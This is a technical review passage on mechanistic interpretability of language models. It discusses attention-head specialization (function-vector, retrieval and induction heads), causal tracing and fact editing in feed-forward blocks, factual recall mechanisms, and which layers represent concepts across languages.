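This is activation patching, so unlike a SAMD score it measures an effect on the output, including any effect that passes through later layers. The number of heads is again set by convention. Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads in every model because Todd's group had done so. That is one head out of 48 in the smallest model, Pythia 70M, and 24 out of 1,200 in GPT-2 XL.

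Their ablations show that the chosen heads matter. They replaced between 1% and 20% of a model's heads with their average output and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt. Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy much more than removing random heads, especially in the larger models. When they removed induction heads but kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, models with more than a billion parameters lost about as much accuracy as they did when random heads were removed.

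This seems to contradict Olsson and colleagues, who attributed in-context learning to induction heads, but the two teams differ mainly in how they measured it. Olsson's team used the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. By that measure, Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters. Which heads count as most important therefore depends on how the experimenter defines in-context learning.

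The function vector comes closest to an effective head among the results on small sets of heads. Yin and Steinhardt added up the average outputs of the top 2% of heads and inserted the sum one third of the way through the layers while the model processed shuffled prompts. The vector restored most of the accuracy in most of the models, but not in Pythia 2.8B. So for a fixed task, one vector can replace the combined output of about 20 heads. But the remaining two thirds of the network still had to apply that vector to the new word. The vector also stays the same whatever that word is, unlike an attention head's output, which is computed anew for each input.

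### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, counted the heads that fetch information from a long text. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that only the needle answers. The needle might say that the best thing to do in San Francisco on a sunny day is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. A head counts as retrieving a token if the model outputs that token while the head's largest attention weight is on the same token in the needle. The head's score is the share of the needle's tokens that it retrieves, averaged over about 600 tests per model. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) still defines the score by the single most-attended token, so a head that consistently gives the right token its second-largest weight scores zero.

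Wu and colleagues call a head a retrieval head if its score is above 0.1. About 3% to 6% of heads qualified in the models they tested, which came from four families. Between 45% and 73% scored exactly zero, and the rest scored between zero and 0.1. In a model with 1,024 heads, these shares would mean 31 to 61 retrieval heads, but roughly 280 to 560 heads that retrieve something at least occasionally. Llama 2 7B has 12 heads that were active in every test.

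| Heads | Model | Number | Share | What set the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "French" module | Gemma 2 2B | 5 of 208 | 2.4% | Gap in ranked scores |
| Safety module | Llama 2 7B | 10 of 1,024 | 1.0% | Inspection of ranked scores |
| Function-vector heads | Llama 2 7B | 20 of 1,024 | 2% | Preset share |
| Retrieval heads | Several | 31 to 61 per 1,024 | 3–6% | Preset score of 0.1 |
| Retrieval heads active in every test | Llama 2 7B, long-context version | 12 of 1,024 | 1.2% | Active in every test |
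| Mary-and-John circuit | GPT-2 small | 26 of 144 | 18% | Tracing back from the output |

Switching off the 50 strongest retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's score on the needle test to below 50, while switching off random heads did much less damage. The models still wrote fluently, but they made up an answer or gave only part of the right one. On questions about recent news articles, removing retrieval heads lowered the F1 score, which measures overlap with the right answer, by up to 23.1%. Removing them made little difference when a model answered directly from what it had learned in training.

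Later training left these heads mostly in place, as it did the SAMD modules. Retrieval scores in a base model correlated above 0.8 with scores in versions trained further for chat or for longer texts.

### From few per concept to few in total

Even if five heads are enough for each concept, a model that handles thousands of concepts may use all its heads. How many it needs depends on how much the sets overlap. Suppose that each concept used $K$ of a model's $N$ heads, chosen at random and independently of the other concepts. After $m$ concepts, the expected share of heads with at least one concept is

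$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{K}{N}\right)^m$$

If each concept's module were 5 heads chosen at random from the 208 in Gemma 2 2B, 50 concepts would together use 70% of the heads and 100 would use 91%. Real modules are surely not random, but Su and colleagues don't report how many heads their modules have in common, so the true share is unknown.

Older work suggests that different heads hold different kinds of information. The first studies dealt with machine translation and pruning, which permanently removes the less useful heads. *Roles and Utilization of Attention Heads in Transformer-based Neural Language Models* (Jo and Myaeng, 2020) reports that Michel and colleagues found by ablation in 2019 that some dedicated heads play a significant role in translation. In the same year, Voita and colleagues developed a way to identify each head's main role.

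Jo and Myaeng trained a separate classifier on the output of every head in seven models, each with 48 to 384 heads, to recover ten properties of a sentence. In most of the models, heads in the lower layers did best on the sentence's length and the depth of its grammatical structure. Heads in the middle layers did best on whether the subject was plural. The best heads for detecting swapped words or an out-of-place noun or verb were mostly in the upper layers.

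The best heads for a property were also spread across layers. In the 144-head version of BERT, an early language model from Google, a classifier that read the final layer could tell whether the subject was plural in 82.0% of cases, and one that read the best single layer could do so in 84.7%. A classifier that read the 12 best heads anywhere in the network, which together make a vector as long as a layer's, reached 88.2%. These probing results don't show whether the model used the information. *Head Pursuit*, which ranks heads by their relevance to target concepts, also reports consistent specialization in newer models for text and for text with images.

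The sets of heads that do different jobs also overlap little. In seven of the 12 models Yin and Steinhardt studied, no head was in the top 2% for both induction and function vectors, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. Representing both abilities would therefore take almost as many heads as the two sets contain in total.

However, Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads using 26 tasks and found that ablating the same heads also mattered on 19 others. Retrieval heads likewise fetch whatever the needle contains. Heads that perform a general operation, such as copying or passing on a task, can thus serve many different contents, and a small set may be enough for all of them. This reading favors Johnson and Huo the most, because their effective head also performs one operation, a weighted average, on whatever content is in the conversation. But it still requires more than one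 head, because copying, retrieving and passing on a task involve mostly different heads.

### When other heads compensate

Ablating heads one at a time can undercount the important ones. If either of two heads can supply an answer, removing one changes nothing, so neither looks important, even though removing both would destroy the answer. When other parts of a network make up for a missing one, researchers call it self-repair, as with the backup heads that Wang's team found in GPT-2 small.

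Wu and colleagues say that retrieval heads also compensate for one another, because a model with only some of them removed still finds part of the needle. But their description fits a division of labor at least as well. Some heads respond to the whole needle sentence and others only to a phrase such as "in Dolores Park", so when the strongest heads are removed, the weaker ones may keep retrieving their own fragments. The needle test doesn't distinguish this from self-repair in the stricter sense, where the remaining heads change what they do, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small did.

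Compensation makes any count of heads uncertain, but it is not necessarily a problem for an effective head. If five heads all copy the same name to the same place, they are the easiest kind to combine, and it hardly matters which of them is active on a given run. The 118 heads outside the Mary-and-John circuit are a harder case, because their effect reverses when the circuit is removed, and an effective head that matched the intact model would not predict that reversal.

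### Functions that don't match individual heads

One head can do several jobs, so a head may not be the right unit for these counts. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven models through training and found that many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads. Strong induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000, after which the induction scores of many of these heads gradually fell. Yin and Steinhardt favor the explanation that these heads switch to a more effective mechanism over the alternative that the heads perform both functions at once. Removing function-vector heads with low induction scores did a lot of damage, which would be surprising if heads mattered because they combined both functions.

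To see everything a head does, researchers have to examine it on ordinary text, not only on prompts about one concept. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic tool for this. The tool shows the texts on which a chosen head is most active, its attention patterns, and measures such as its induction score. It can also break down a single attention link between two tokens into pairs of underlying features. According to *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026), the website Neuronpedia has made the tool available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Anyone could use it to check whether the heads in a "safety" or "French" module are also active on unrelated text.

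One function can also be spread over multiple heads, and a theoretical result suggests that training begins this way. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (Im, Oh and colleagues, 2026) derives approximate formulas for the weights early in training, for models made only of attention layers that start from small random weights. The formulas are the same for every layer, so associations such as the one between "bird" and "flew" start to form in all layers at the same time, and the layers only become different later. Because the theory covers only early training, it doesn't show how concentrated such associations are in a finished model.

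Attention superposition is the idea that a layer performs more functions than it has heads, with some heads sharing several functions and some functions spread across several heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues say their team at Anthropic made it a research priority, partly because a toy model had shown the effect. They ask readers to treat their results as preliminary.

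*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) tries to undo this mixing. It trains thousands of much simpler heads to replace a layer's ordinary ones, with only a few active at any time. An ordinary head in GPT-2 small can write to the residual stream in up to 64 directions, because its value vectors have 64 numbers, while each simpler head can write in only one. The simpler heads include cleaner and more specialized versions of known heads, such as induction heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 ordinary heads per layer, the method also found a family of simple heads for arithmetic, each performing one elementary operation.

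Researchers choose the number of simple heads, just as they choose $K$ in SAMD, so neither "thousands" nor "3 to 10" is a natural constant. But if this decomposition is closer to how attention works, a module of five ordinary heads may contain many separate functions, only some of which concern the concept. An effective head that stood for the whole module would combine all of these functions.

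## How a model recalls a fact, and the part played by feed-forward blocks

An effective head has no feed-forward blocks, and factual recall is a good test of what those blocks contribute to a real network. To complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", a model has to produce "Paris", which no head can copy from the prompt because the word doesn't appear there.

Researchers split such a prompt into a subject ("The Eiffel Tower"), a relation ("is in the city of") and an attribute ("Paris"). The two most important positions are "Tower", the last token of the subject, where attention can first combine the whole name, and "of", the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Attention can't draw on later tokens, so the vector at "Tower" receives nothing from "city". The same vector therefore has to serve for questions about the tower's city, height or builder.

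### Restoring one state at a time

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching used to look for the states that carry a fact. They ran the 48-layer GPT-2 XL in three ways on 1,000 prompts it could complete correctly.

1. In the clean run, they recorded every vector. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0%.
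2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, with a spread three times that of ordinary token vectors. The probability fell to 8.47%.
3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back one recorded vector, at one token and one layer, and let the model compute the rest.

If $o$ is the right answer, the indirect effect of the vector at token $i$ and layer $l$ is the probability that restoring it recovers:

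$$\mathrm{IE}_i^{(l)} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

The noise removed about 18.6 percentage points, the total effect. Restoring the final-layer vector at "of" recovered all of it, but only because the model computes its prediction from that vector. The discovery was a second site where restoration helped, at the last token of the subject in much earlier layers.

| What the researchers restored | Position | Peak layer (counted from 0) | Average gain |
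|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | Last token of the subject | 15 | 8.7 points |
| Feed-forward outputs of ten layers | Last token of the subject | 17 | 6.6 points |
| Attention outputs of ten layers | Last token of the subject | Not stated | 1.6 points |
| Attention outputs of ten layers | Last token of the prompt | 32 | 8.0 points |

Meng and colleagues restored ten layers at a time because restoring just one layer's feed-forward or attention output had almost no effect. The peaks are therefore the centers of broad regions. The need for ten layers suggests that the information builds up gradually.

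To test whether the feed-forward blocks themselves contribute to recall, the researchers froze the blocks' outputs at the subject's last token at their corrupted values, then restored vectors as before. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect because they depended on later blocks to process them, while those from higher layers kept most of their effect. Freezing attention in the same way made no comparable difference.

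Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle feed-forward blocks work like a lookup table. Given a vector that identifies the subject, each block adds properties of that subject, and attention in the upper layers then copies the sum to the last token.

They tested this idea by editing single facts. The second matrix $W$ of a feed-forward block turns an inner vector $k$, the "key", into an output $Wk$, the "value". To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, they found the key $k_*$ for "Space Needle" and a value $v_*$ that leads the model to answer "Paris". Then they changed one matrix in one layer:

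$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C$ summarizes the keys that the block produces on Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, and the output for another key $k$ hardly changes if $(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k$ is close to zero. The edited models gave the new answer for 99.8% of 10,000 test statements. Editing one feed-forward block can therefore change a fact the model recalls without changing any attention head's weights.

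A successful edit doesn't prove that the edited layer held the old fact. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the best layer to edit is largely unrelated to the layer that causal tracing picks out. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for such experiments, found that the traced layer changes with the wording. For prompts about the Eiffel Tower completed by "Paris", tracing picked out layer 16 with "is in the middle of", layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 with "remains the most iconic structure in". Causal tracing can separate an early region from a late one, but it doesn't reliably identify a single layer.

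### Enrichment, then extraction

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how the fact gets from the subject to the end of the prompt. They tested GPT-2 XL and GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters) on about 1,200 prompts each. In their first experiment, they stopped the last token from attending to chosen tokens in nine neighboring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J.

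Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the critical layers were earlier. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, "of" would therefore first collect information about the relation (that the question is about a city) and then information about the tower.

Geva and colleagues next examined what the subject's vector contains by then. They applied the logit lens to the subject's last token at each layer, took the 50 highest-scoring words or word fragments, and counted how many occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the list at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". The share found in those passages rose through the layers to almost 50%, compared with 4.1% for the average of the subject's starting vectors.

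This enrichment comes mainly from the early feed-forward blocks. When the researchers set ten consecutive early blocks to zero at the subject's last token, the share of related tokens at layer 40 fell by about 88%. Zeroing attention in the same way lowered it by less than 30%. The measure is rough, since a word can occur in a Wikipedia passage without being a fact about its subject, and the logit lens is least accurate in early layers. These problems alone are unlikely to explain such a large difference.

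Attention does more of the last step, extracting the answer, than feed-forward blocks do. Geva and colleagues counted an extraction whenever the combined output of a layer's attention heads at the last token, multiplied by the unembedding, ranked the model's final answer first. In GPT-2 XL, this happened for 68.2% of the prompts, in about two layers per prompt, mostly upper layers. By the same test, feed-forward blocks extracted the answer for 31.3% of the prompts. When the last token could not attend to the subject, attention's extraction rate fell to 30.2%.

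The answer had an average rank of about 1,000 in the subject's vector, and the heads raised it to first place, so they do more than pass on the most prominent word. In 30.2% of the extractions, the value and output matrices of some head already mapped one of the subject's tokens to the answer, so heads also store facts. Extraction still depends on the processing in earlier layers. Giving the upper layers a version of the subject's vector from an early layer lowered the extraction rate by up to 50%.

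For a single prompt, these results fit Johnson and Huo's sentence well, since attention in about two late layers extracts the answer. Across all prompts, the mappings were spread over 150 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads, or 12.5%, mostly between layers 24 and 45. Some of these heads contained hundreds of mappings, but none covered every fact.

### Several routes to one answer

The heads that extract the answer also differ in what they contribute. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, used direct attribution on Pythia 2.8B and split each head's contribution according to the tokens it came from. They found four mechanisms that raise the logit of the right answer, all at the last token:

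- Subject heads attend to the subject and bring out facts about it, whether or not the prompt asks for them. One of them promotes "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".
- Relation heads attend to the relation and promote many possible answers, such as a range of cities, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads attend to both and combine the two effects.
- Feed-forward blocks at the last token promote the whole class of possible answers, without favoring the right one.

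Most of these mechanisms would often fail alone, but their contributions add up. Suppose the only candidates are "Paris", "iron" and "London", all starting at a logit of 0. If subject heads add 2 to "Paris" and "iron", each of those two words has a probability of 47%. If relation heads then add 2 to "Paris" and "London", "Paris" has a logit of 4 and the others have 2, so the probability of "Paris" rises to 79%.

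Chughtai and colleagues used a small, handwritten set of facts and counted a prompt as correct if the answer was among the model's top ten tokens. They found similar mechanisms in other models, though the relation heads in larger models seemed to depend more on the subject.

Additive routes are easier to combine than heads that change where later heads attend. A single mixed head can draw on both the subject and the relation. But subject heads are narrow. One in layer 22 promotes "basketball" and no other sport, so representing many kinds of facts would still take many heads.

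Additivity also makes some of the feed-forward contribution easier to ignore. Johnson and Huo compare two answers, such as "Round" and "Flat". If the feed-forward blocks at the last token raise both words equally because both describe a shape, subtracting one score from the other cancels the increase. In Chughtai's data the increases were not exactly equal, but the differences hardly varied with the subject, so a constant could correct for most of them. No similar correction removes the enrichment at the subject, which distinguishes one answer from another.

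### What newer models confirm and revise

Choe, Cho and colleagues repeated causal tracing on 17 models, with 100 facts for each, in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025). GPT and Llama models showed the familiar pattern, in which early feed-forward blocks at the subject's last token had a large effect. In Alibaba's Qwen models and the DeepSeek models built on them, early attention at that token also had a large effect.

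Their second test gave a different result. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, returning the most important attention layers to their corrupted state removed only 8% of the recovered effect, while doing the same to the most important feed-forward layers removed 84%. Choe and colleagues suggest that information can get around a blocked attention layer by other paths. They then set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero. In Qwen, doing this to early attention layers clearly reduced the number of subject-related words in the model's top predictions. They conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention.

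Another possible explanation is that a model has to join "Eiffel" and "Tower" before a feed-forward block can look up the name. Removing early attention would then do damage even if the blocks stored every fact. Choe's team leaves the cause open, and one of its hypotheses concerns how the models split names into tokens. On either explanation, the work happens in early layers, so the Qwen results don't add support for the claim that final layers dominate.

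Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested which layers need to process the subject. They used 2,000 prompts per model on Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). First they froze the subject's vectors at one layer and gave that same version to all later layers, which still processed the other tokens normally. The earliest layer at which they could freeze the vectors and still get a correct answer was, on average, 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting from 0.

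They then looked for layers that the subject could skip. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only selected layers process Merkel's vectors, and in the layers between they used vectors from a prompt about Bill Gates instead. If the model still answered "German", the skipped layers were unnecessary. The shortest working sequences the search found had about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen. A third of the sequences in Llama and 79% of those in Qwen skipped at least one layer.

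For more than 80% of the facts, Hochman and colleagues also found a second sequence of layers that led to the right answer. The second sequences were longer and ended, on average, at layer 13.9 in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen. The researchers don't know whether the models use them in normal operation, but they argue that the usual picture, in which a fact is stored in specific feed-forward layers, is too simple. Because their method treats a layer's attention and feed-forward block as one unit, it can't show which of the two is responsible.

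Their results also suggest that a late head reading one finished vector is not always enough to recall the fact. When the upper layers received the completed subject vectors but the lower layers had only those of the substitute subject, Llama failed on 44.5% of the prompts and Qwen on 56%. For these prompts, other tokens must have collected information about the subject before its vectors were complete.

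The division into an early and a late site seems to extend beyond ordinary language models to masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks throughout a text instead of always predicting the next token. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same two sites in all four models it traced. Feed-forward blocks dominated at the subject, and attention dominated in the upper layers at the answer's position.

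Geva's, Choe's and Hochman's groups all used prompts from CounterFact, which Meng's group made, and selected facts that the models could already recall. Their results may therefore not carry over to content in a long conversation, or to a distinction as broad as desirable versus undesirable.

### Facts that take two steps

Answering some questions requires using one fact to find another. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. The answer is Austin, but the model first has to work out that the state is Texas. The researchers identified an internal step for "Texas" and could manipulate it.

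Their method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of how internal features influence one another on a single prompt. The features come from transcoders, which are networks that imitate what feed-forward blocks do, using many separate features that people can often interpret. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which adapts the method to models that also take images, defines the influence of feature $s$ on feature $t$ as

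$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on that prompt.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) tested whether the intermediate step appears regularly. Its automatic procedure found the step in 97 of 100 questions about the capitals of states and countries, and people found it in two of the other three. Switching the step off lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling its strength raised it, including on questions the model had got wrong.

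*ACE* (2025), a study of editing chains of facts in GPT-J and Qwen3 8B, describes a related pattern at the level of single neurons, in which "query" neurons activate "value" neurons one after another along the chain.

The graphs freeze the attention patterns, so they can't show why a head attended where it did, as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) explains. This biases the graphs towards the work of feed-forward blocks. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by explaining each attention pattern through pairs of features and adding the result to the graph.

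Newer models can follow longer chains. Redwood Research reports that recent models answer two-step and three-step questions without writing out any reasoning. Their performance on two-step questions improves smoothly when the prompt repeats the problem or contains meaningless filler tokens. The extra tokens give the model more positions to work at in parallel, though they add no layers.

An effective head makes only one pass over its input, so it could answer "Austin" only if the vectors it received already contained "Texas".

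### What attention could do without the blocks

In principle, attention can recall facts without a feed-forward block. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives three designs for a transformer that returns the right attribute for $N$ subjects and $R$ relations. In the first, attention weights all tokens equally, and a feed-forward block with on the order of $R\log N$ neurons selects the attribute. The second has no feed-forward block and needs $R$ heads, one for each relation. The third has two heads per layer and $1 + \log R$ layers. With 16 relations and a logarithm to base 2, the second design needs 16 heads in one layer, and the third needs ten heads across five layers.

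These designs are sufficient, but smaller ones may exist. In the second design, one head is enough for one relation. This is the most favorable case for Johnson and Huo, whose example conversation keeps to one question, the shape of the Earth. Real models vary in how closely they resemble this case. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that how much a relation's features concentrate in individual heads depends on how specific the relation is.

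Feed-forward blocks can also store the facts on their own. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive formulas for building, without training, a block that stores a given set of facts. The number of facts the block can store grows with its size at the best rate information theory allows. These blocks work inside a transformer, and swapping one for another changes which facts the model recalls.

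Experiments on real models support a late attention model as a description of the last step. Given the vectors at "Tower" and "of", heads in the upper layers usually extract "Paris", and a formula for attention might predict when they do. But the connection between the tower and the city comes largely from much earlier feed-forward blocks. Editing one of those blocks to place the tower in Rome changes the answer, even though every head keeps the same weights. A one-head model could predict the new answer only from vectors measured again in the edited network.

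Johnson and Huo extend their theory to feed-forward blocks and layer normalization by representing both as an added nonlinearity. This leads to an approximate logistic map, a simple formula that computes each state from the one before, and gives their model a wider range of behavior after the output has turned undesirable. But it treats the blocks as a general curve, which contains no specific facts, such as those about the Eiffel Tower or the shape of the Earth.

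## Which layers hold concepts, from reading layers and removing them

The experiments on factual recall locate much of the processing in early and middle layers, but facts are only one kind of content. To find where networks represent meaning more generally, researchers either read the vectors at every layer or remove layers and measure the damage. Their answers differ, partly because "processing" a concept can mean several things. A layer can hold a concept that earlier layers built, build a new one, change the odds between candidate answers, or turn a concept into a particular word.

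### Which layer's vectors are most useful

Applications that sort or search texts usually represent each text by a vector from a language model's last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested vectors from every layer of several models on 32 tasks, such as classifying texts, grouping similar ones and reordering search results. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain was between 2% and 16%. The best layer was often around the middle of the network, which would be layer 12 in a 24-layer model such as Pythia 410M. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) had already reported a gain of at least 2% for that model and two others.

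Part of the gain comes from picking the best of many intermediate layers after seeing the scores, then comparing it with the single last layer. But intermediate layers also scored higher than the last layer when Skean and colleagues averaged each layer's score over all 32 tasks, which is harder to attribute to chance.

To see what changes in the middle, the researchers measured how many independent directions a text occupies. They stacked the vectors of its tokens at one layer into a matrix $Z$, computed the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $ZZ^\top$ and took the entropy of their shares:

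$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

If all the vectors point the same way, one eigenvalue accounts for the whole total and $S$ is 0. If the vectors are divided equally among four perpendicular directions, $S$ is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. In the Pythia models, the entropy dips in the middle layers, and the dip is deeper in the larger models. Skean and colleagues interpret this as compression that keeps the essential features of a text and discards noise.

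They attribute the pattern to training on next-token prediction, and their main evidence is from image models. Four vision transformers became steadily more accurate towards the final layer, while a fifth, which predicts the next patch of an image, peaked in the middle. One model is weak evidence for this explanation. BERT also fits the explanation poorly, because it fills in blanks instead of predicting the next token, but its intermediate layers still beat its last one.

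As with probing, these scores don't show which layers produced the information or whether the network relies on it.

### One concept in several languages

Translation can help separate a concept from the word for it. *When Meanings Meet* (2026), which studies how shared concepts develop during training, uses MILL for the concept shared by the English "mill" and the French "moulin". A layer that represents MILL the same way for both languages holds something more abstract than either word.

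Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, looked for such layers in Meta's Llama 2 models, whose training data was about 90% English. A typical prompt gives four French words with their Chinese translations, then the word "fleur" (flower), and the model has to continue with the Chinese word for it. The researchers applied the logit lens to the last token at every layer and tracked the probability of the Chinese word and of the English "flower". In the largest model, which has 80 layers, they found three phases:

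- In layers 1 to 40, neither word had any noticeable probability, and the prediction was close to uniform over the whole vocabulary.
- In layers 41 to 70, the English word dominated, although the prompt contained no English.
- In layers 71 to 80, the Chinese word took over.

This looks as if the model translates into English first and into Chinese afterwards. Wendler and colleagues think that is too simple, because most of the vector in the second phase has little to do with any word. They measured this with what they call token energy. If $u_t$ is the unembedding vector of token $t$ and $v$ is the size of the vocabulary, the energy $E$ of a vector $h$ compares its alignment with the token vectors to their alignment with one another:

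$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\frac{1}{v}\sum_t \cos^2(h,u_t)}{\frac{1}{v^2}\sum_{s,t}\cos^2(u_s,u_t)}$$

A random token's vector would have an energy of about 1. The model's vectors stayed near 0.2 until layer 70, then rose to 0.3 as the model shifted to predicting the Chinese word. Wendler and colleagues conclude that layers 41 to 70 work with abstract concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because most of the training data was English. They admit they know little about how this "concept space" is organized.

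The logit lens detects only what already points towards an output token, so it could miss a concept in layer 30. It also can't show that the network uses what the lens detects.

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used activation patching on newer models to avoid both problems. They collected passages that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another, for example into English from Hindi but not from Kashmiri. Then they copied the residual-stream vector at the last token of the prompt from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time. For comparison, they also copied vectors from successful translations of unrelated passages, and an average over many passages. If a vector from an unrelated passage works just as well, the vector at that layer is not supplying the content.

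In Google's 34-layer Gemma 3 4B, patching did almost nothing before layer 15. At layer 16, any of these vectors could switch the output to English, whether or not the passage was the right one. At layer 17, the right passage began to help and the wrong one began to hurt. The same change appeared on a reading test with four options per question. When the vectors came from a run that had answered the same question correctly in another language, the model got 22% of answers right with patching at layer 16 and 71% with patching at layer 17. Vectors from unrelated questions never did much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

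| Model | Total layers | Default to English | Content | Choice between related languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The content column is the most reliable, since translation and reading gave the same layer in Gemma and the pattern recurred in all three models. The last column, which has much weaker evidence, records the layer at which patching could turn one language into a closely related one, such as Norwegian into Swedish. In Gemma, this worked for only about one in ten passages. For more distant pairs, such as Khmer and Chinese, it worked in over 40% of cases, mostly at layers 22 to 24.

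By the middle of these networks, the last token's vector contains enough of the content for the remaining layers to give the right answer. Qian and Scherrer point out that this is where the information becomes available at that position, and that the network may have computed it earlier at other tokens. The table therefore shows the latest layer at which the network could have computed the content.

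Comparisons of whole layers put the peak somewhat higher. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes earlier work on multilingual models in which the similarity between languages rose until about three quarters of the way up and then fell. That would be about layer 60 in an 80-layer network, well inside Wendler's second phase.

### Concepts a model could put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) extended this kind of reading to Anthropic's Claude models. In neuroscience, a "global workspace" is a small set of contents that many brain processes can use at once. The researchers looked for something similar in a language model, starting with concepts the model could report if asked.

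Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It estimates how a small change to the vector $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$ would move the final-layer vectors at that token and all later ones, on average over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Multiplying a vector by $J_\ell$ and then by the unembedding matrix ranks words by how strongly the vector tends to make the model produce them, either next or later. The logit lens is the special case where $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. Because of the averaging, the J-lens can detect a concept that doesn't affect the next word.

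In one test, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" in the earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers it gave only "edly", the rest of the word.

The paper measures depth on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of by layer number. Readouts were mostly noise in the first third. Abstract content that persisted from one token to the next appeared between about 38 and 92, which would be about layers 30 to 74 in an 80-layer network. Above 92, the lens mostly showed the next token.

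Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that early layers would also look empty if the lens failed there, so they ran a check that doesn't use the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and ended each with a blend of the starting vectors of two countries. In early layers, the vector at that position shifted smoothly as they changed the proportions. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them. This shows that something changes at this depth, but it doesn't rule out reportable concepts in earlier layers.

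Another experiment matters for any model that, like Johnson and Huo's, measures concepts with averaged vectors. Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each concept by averaging and subtracting, then split it into a part that a few J-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part held only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance. But when they asked the model to think of, say, a sport, and swapped one sport for another using only this part, the new sport was among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for a swap of the same size using the remainder.

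If D minus B has a similar composition, a dot product with the whole vector could mostly reflect content that has little direct influence on the model's output. The dot product might still predict the output if that content is correlated with the part that does influence it.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token over a range of layers. When the range was wide, accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. Scores for classifying sentiment and for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed. Performance on math problems held up much better when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. A network can therefore do some tasks that seem to require concepts even when much of this middle-layer content is removed.

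### What happens when layers are missing

In 2024, Gromov and colleagues removed half the layers of a network without significantly lowering its MMLU score, but its math performance declined. Lad and colleagues found that models tolerate skipping a layer or swapping two adjacent layers, except at the very beginning and end of the stack. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) cites both results.

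The pruning results may mean that the removed layers do little, but they may equally mean that MMLU is an undemanding test, since the score also hardly changed when Gurnee and colleagues removed the content that two-step reasoning depends on. The failure in math fits this second reading. Lad's exception is more useful for the claim about final layers, because it means the last layers do something that the others can't take over.

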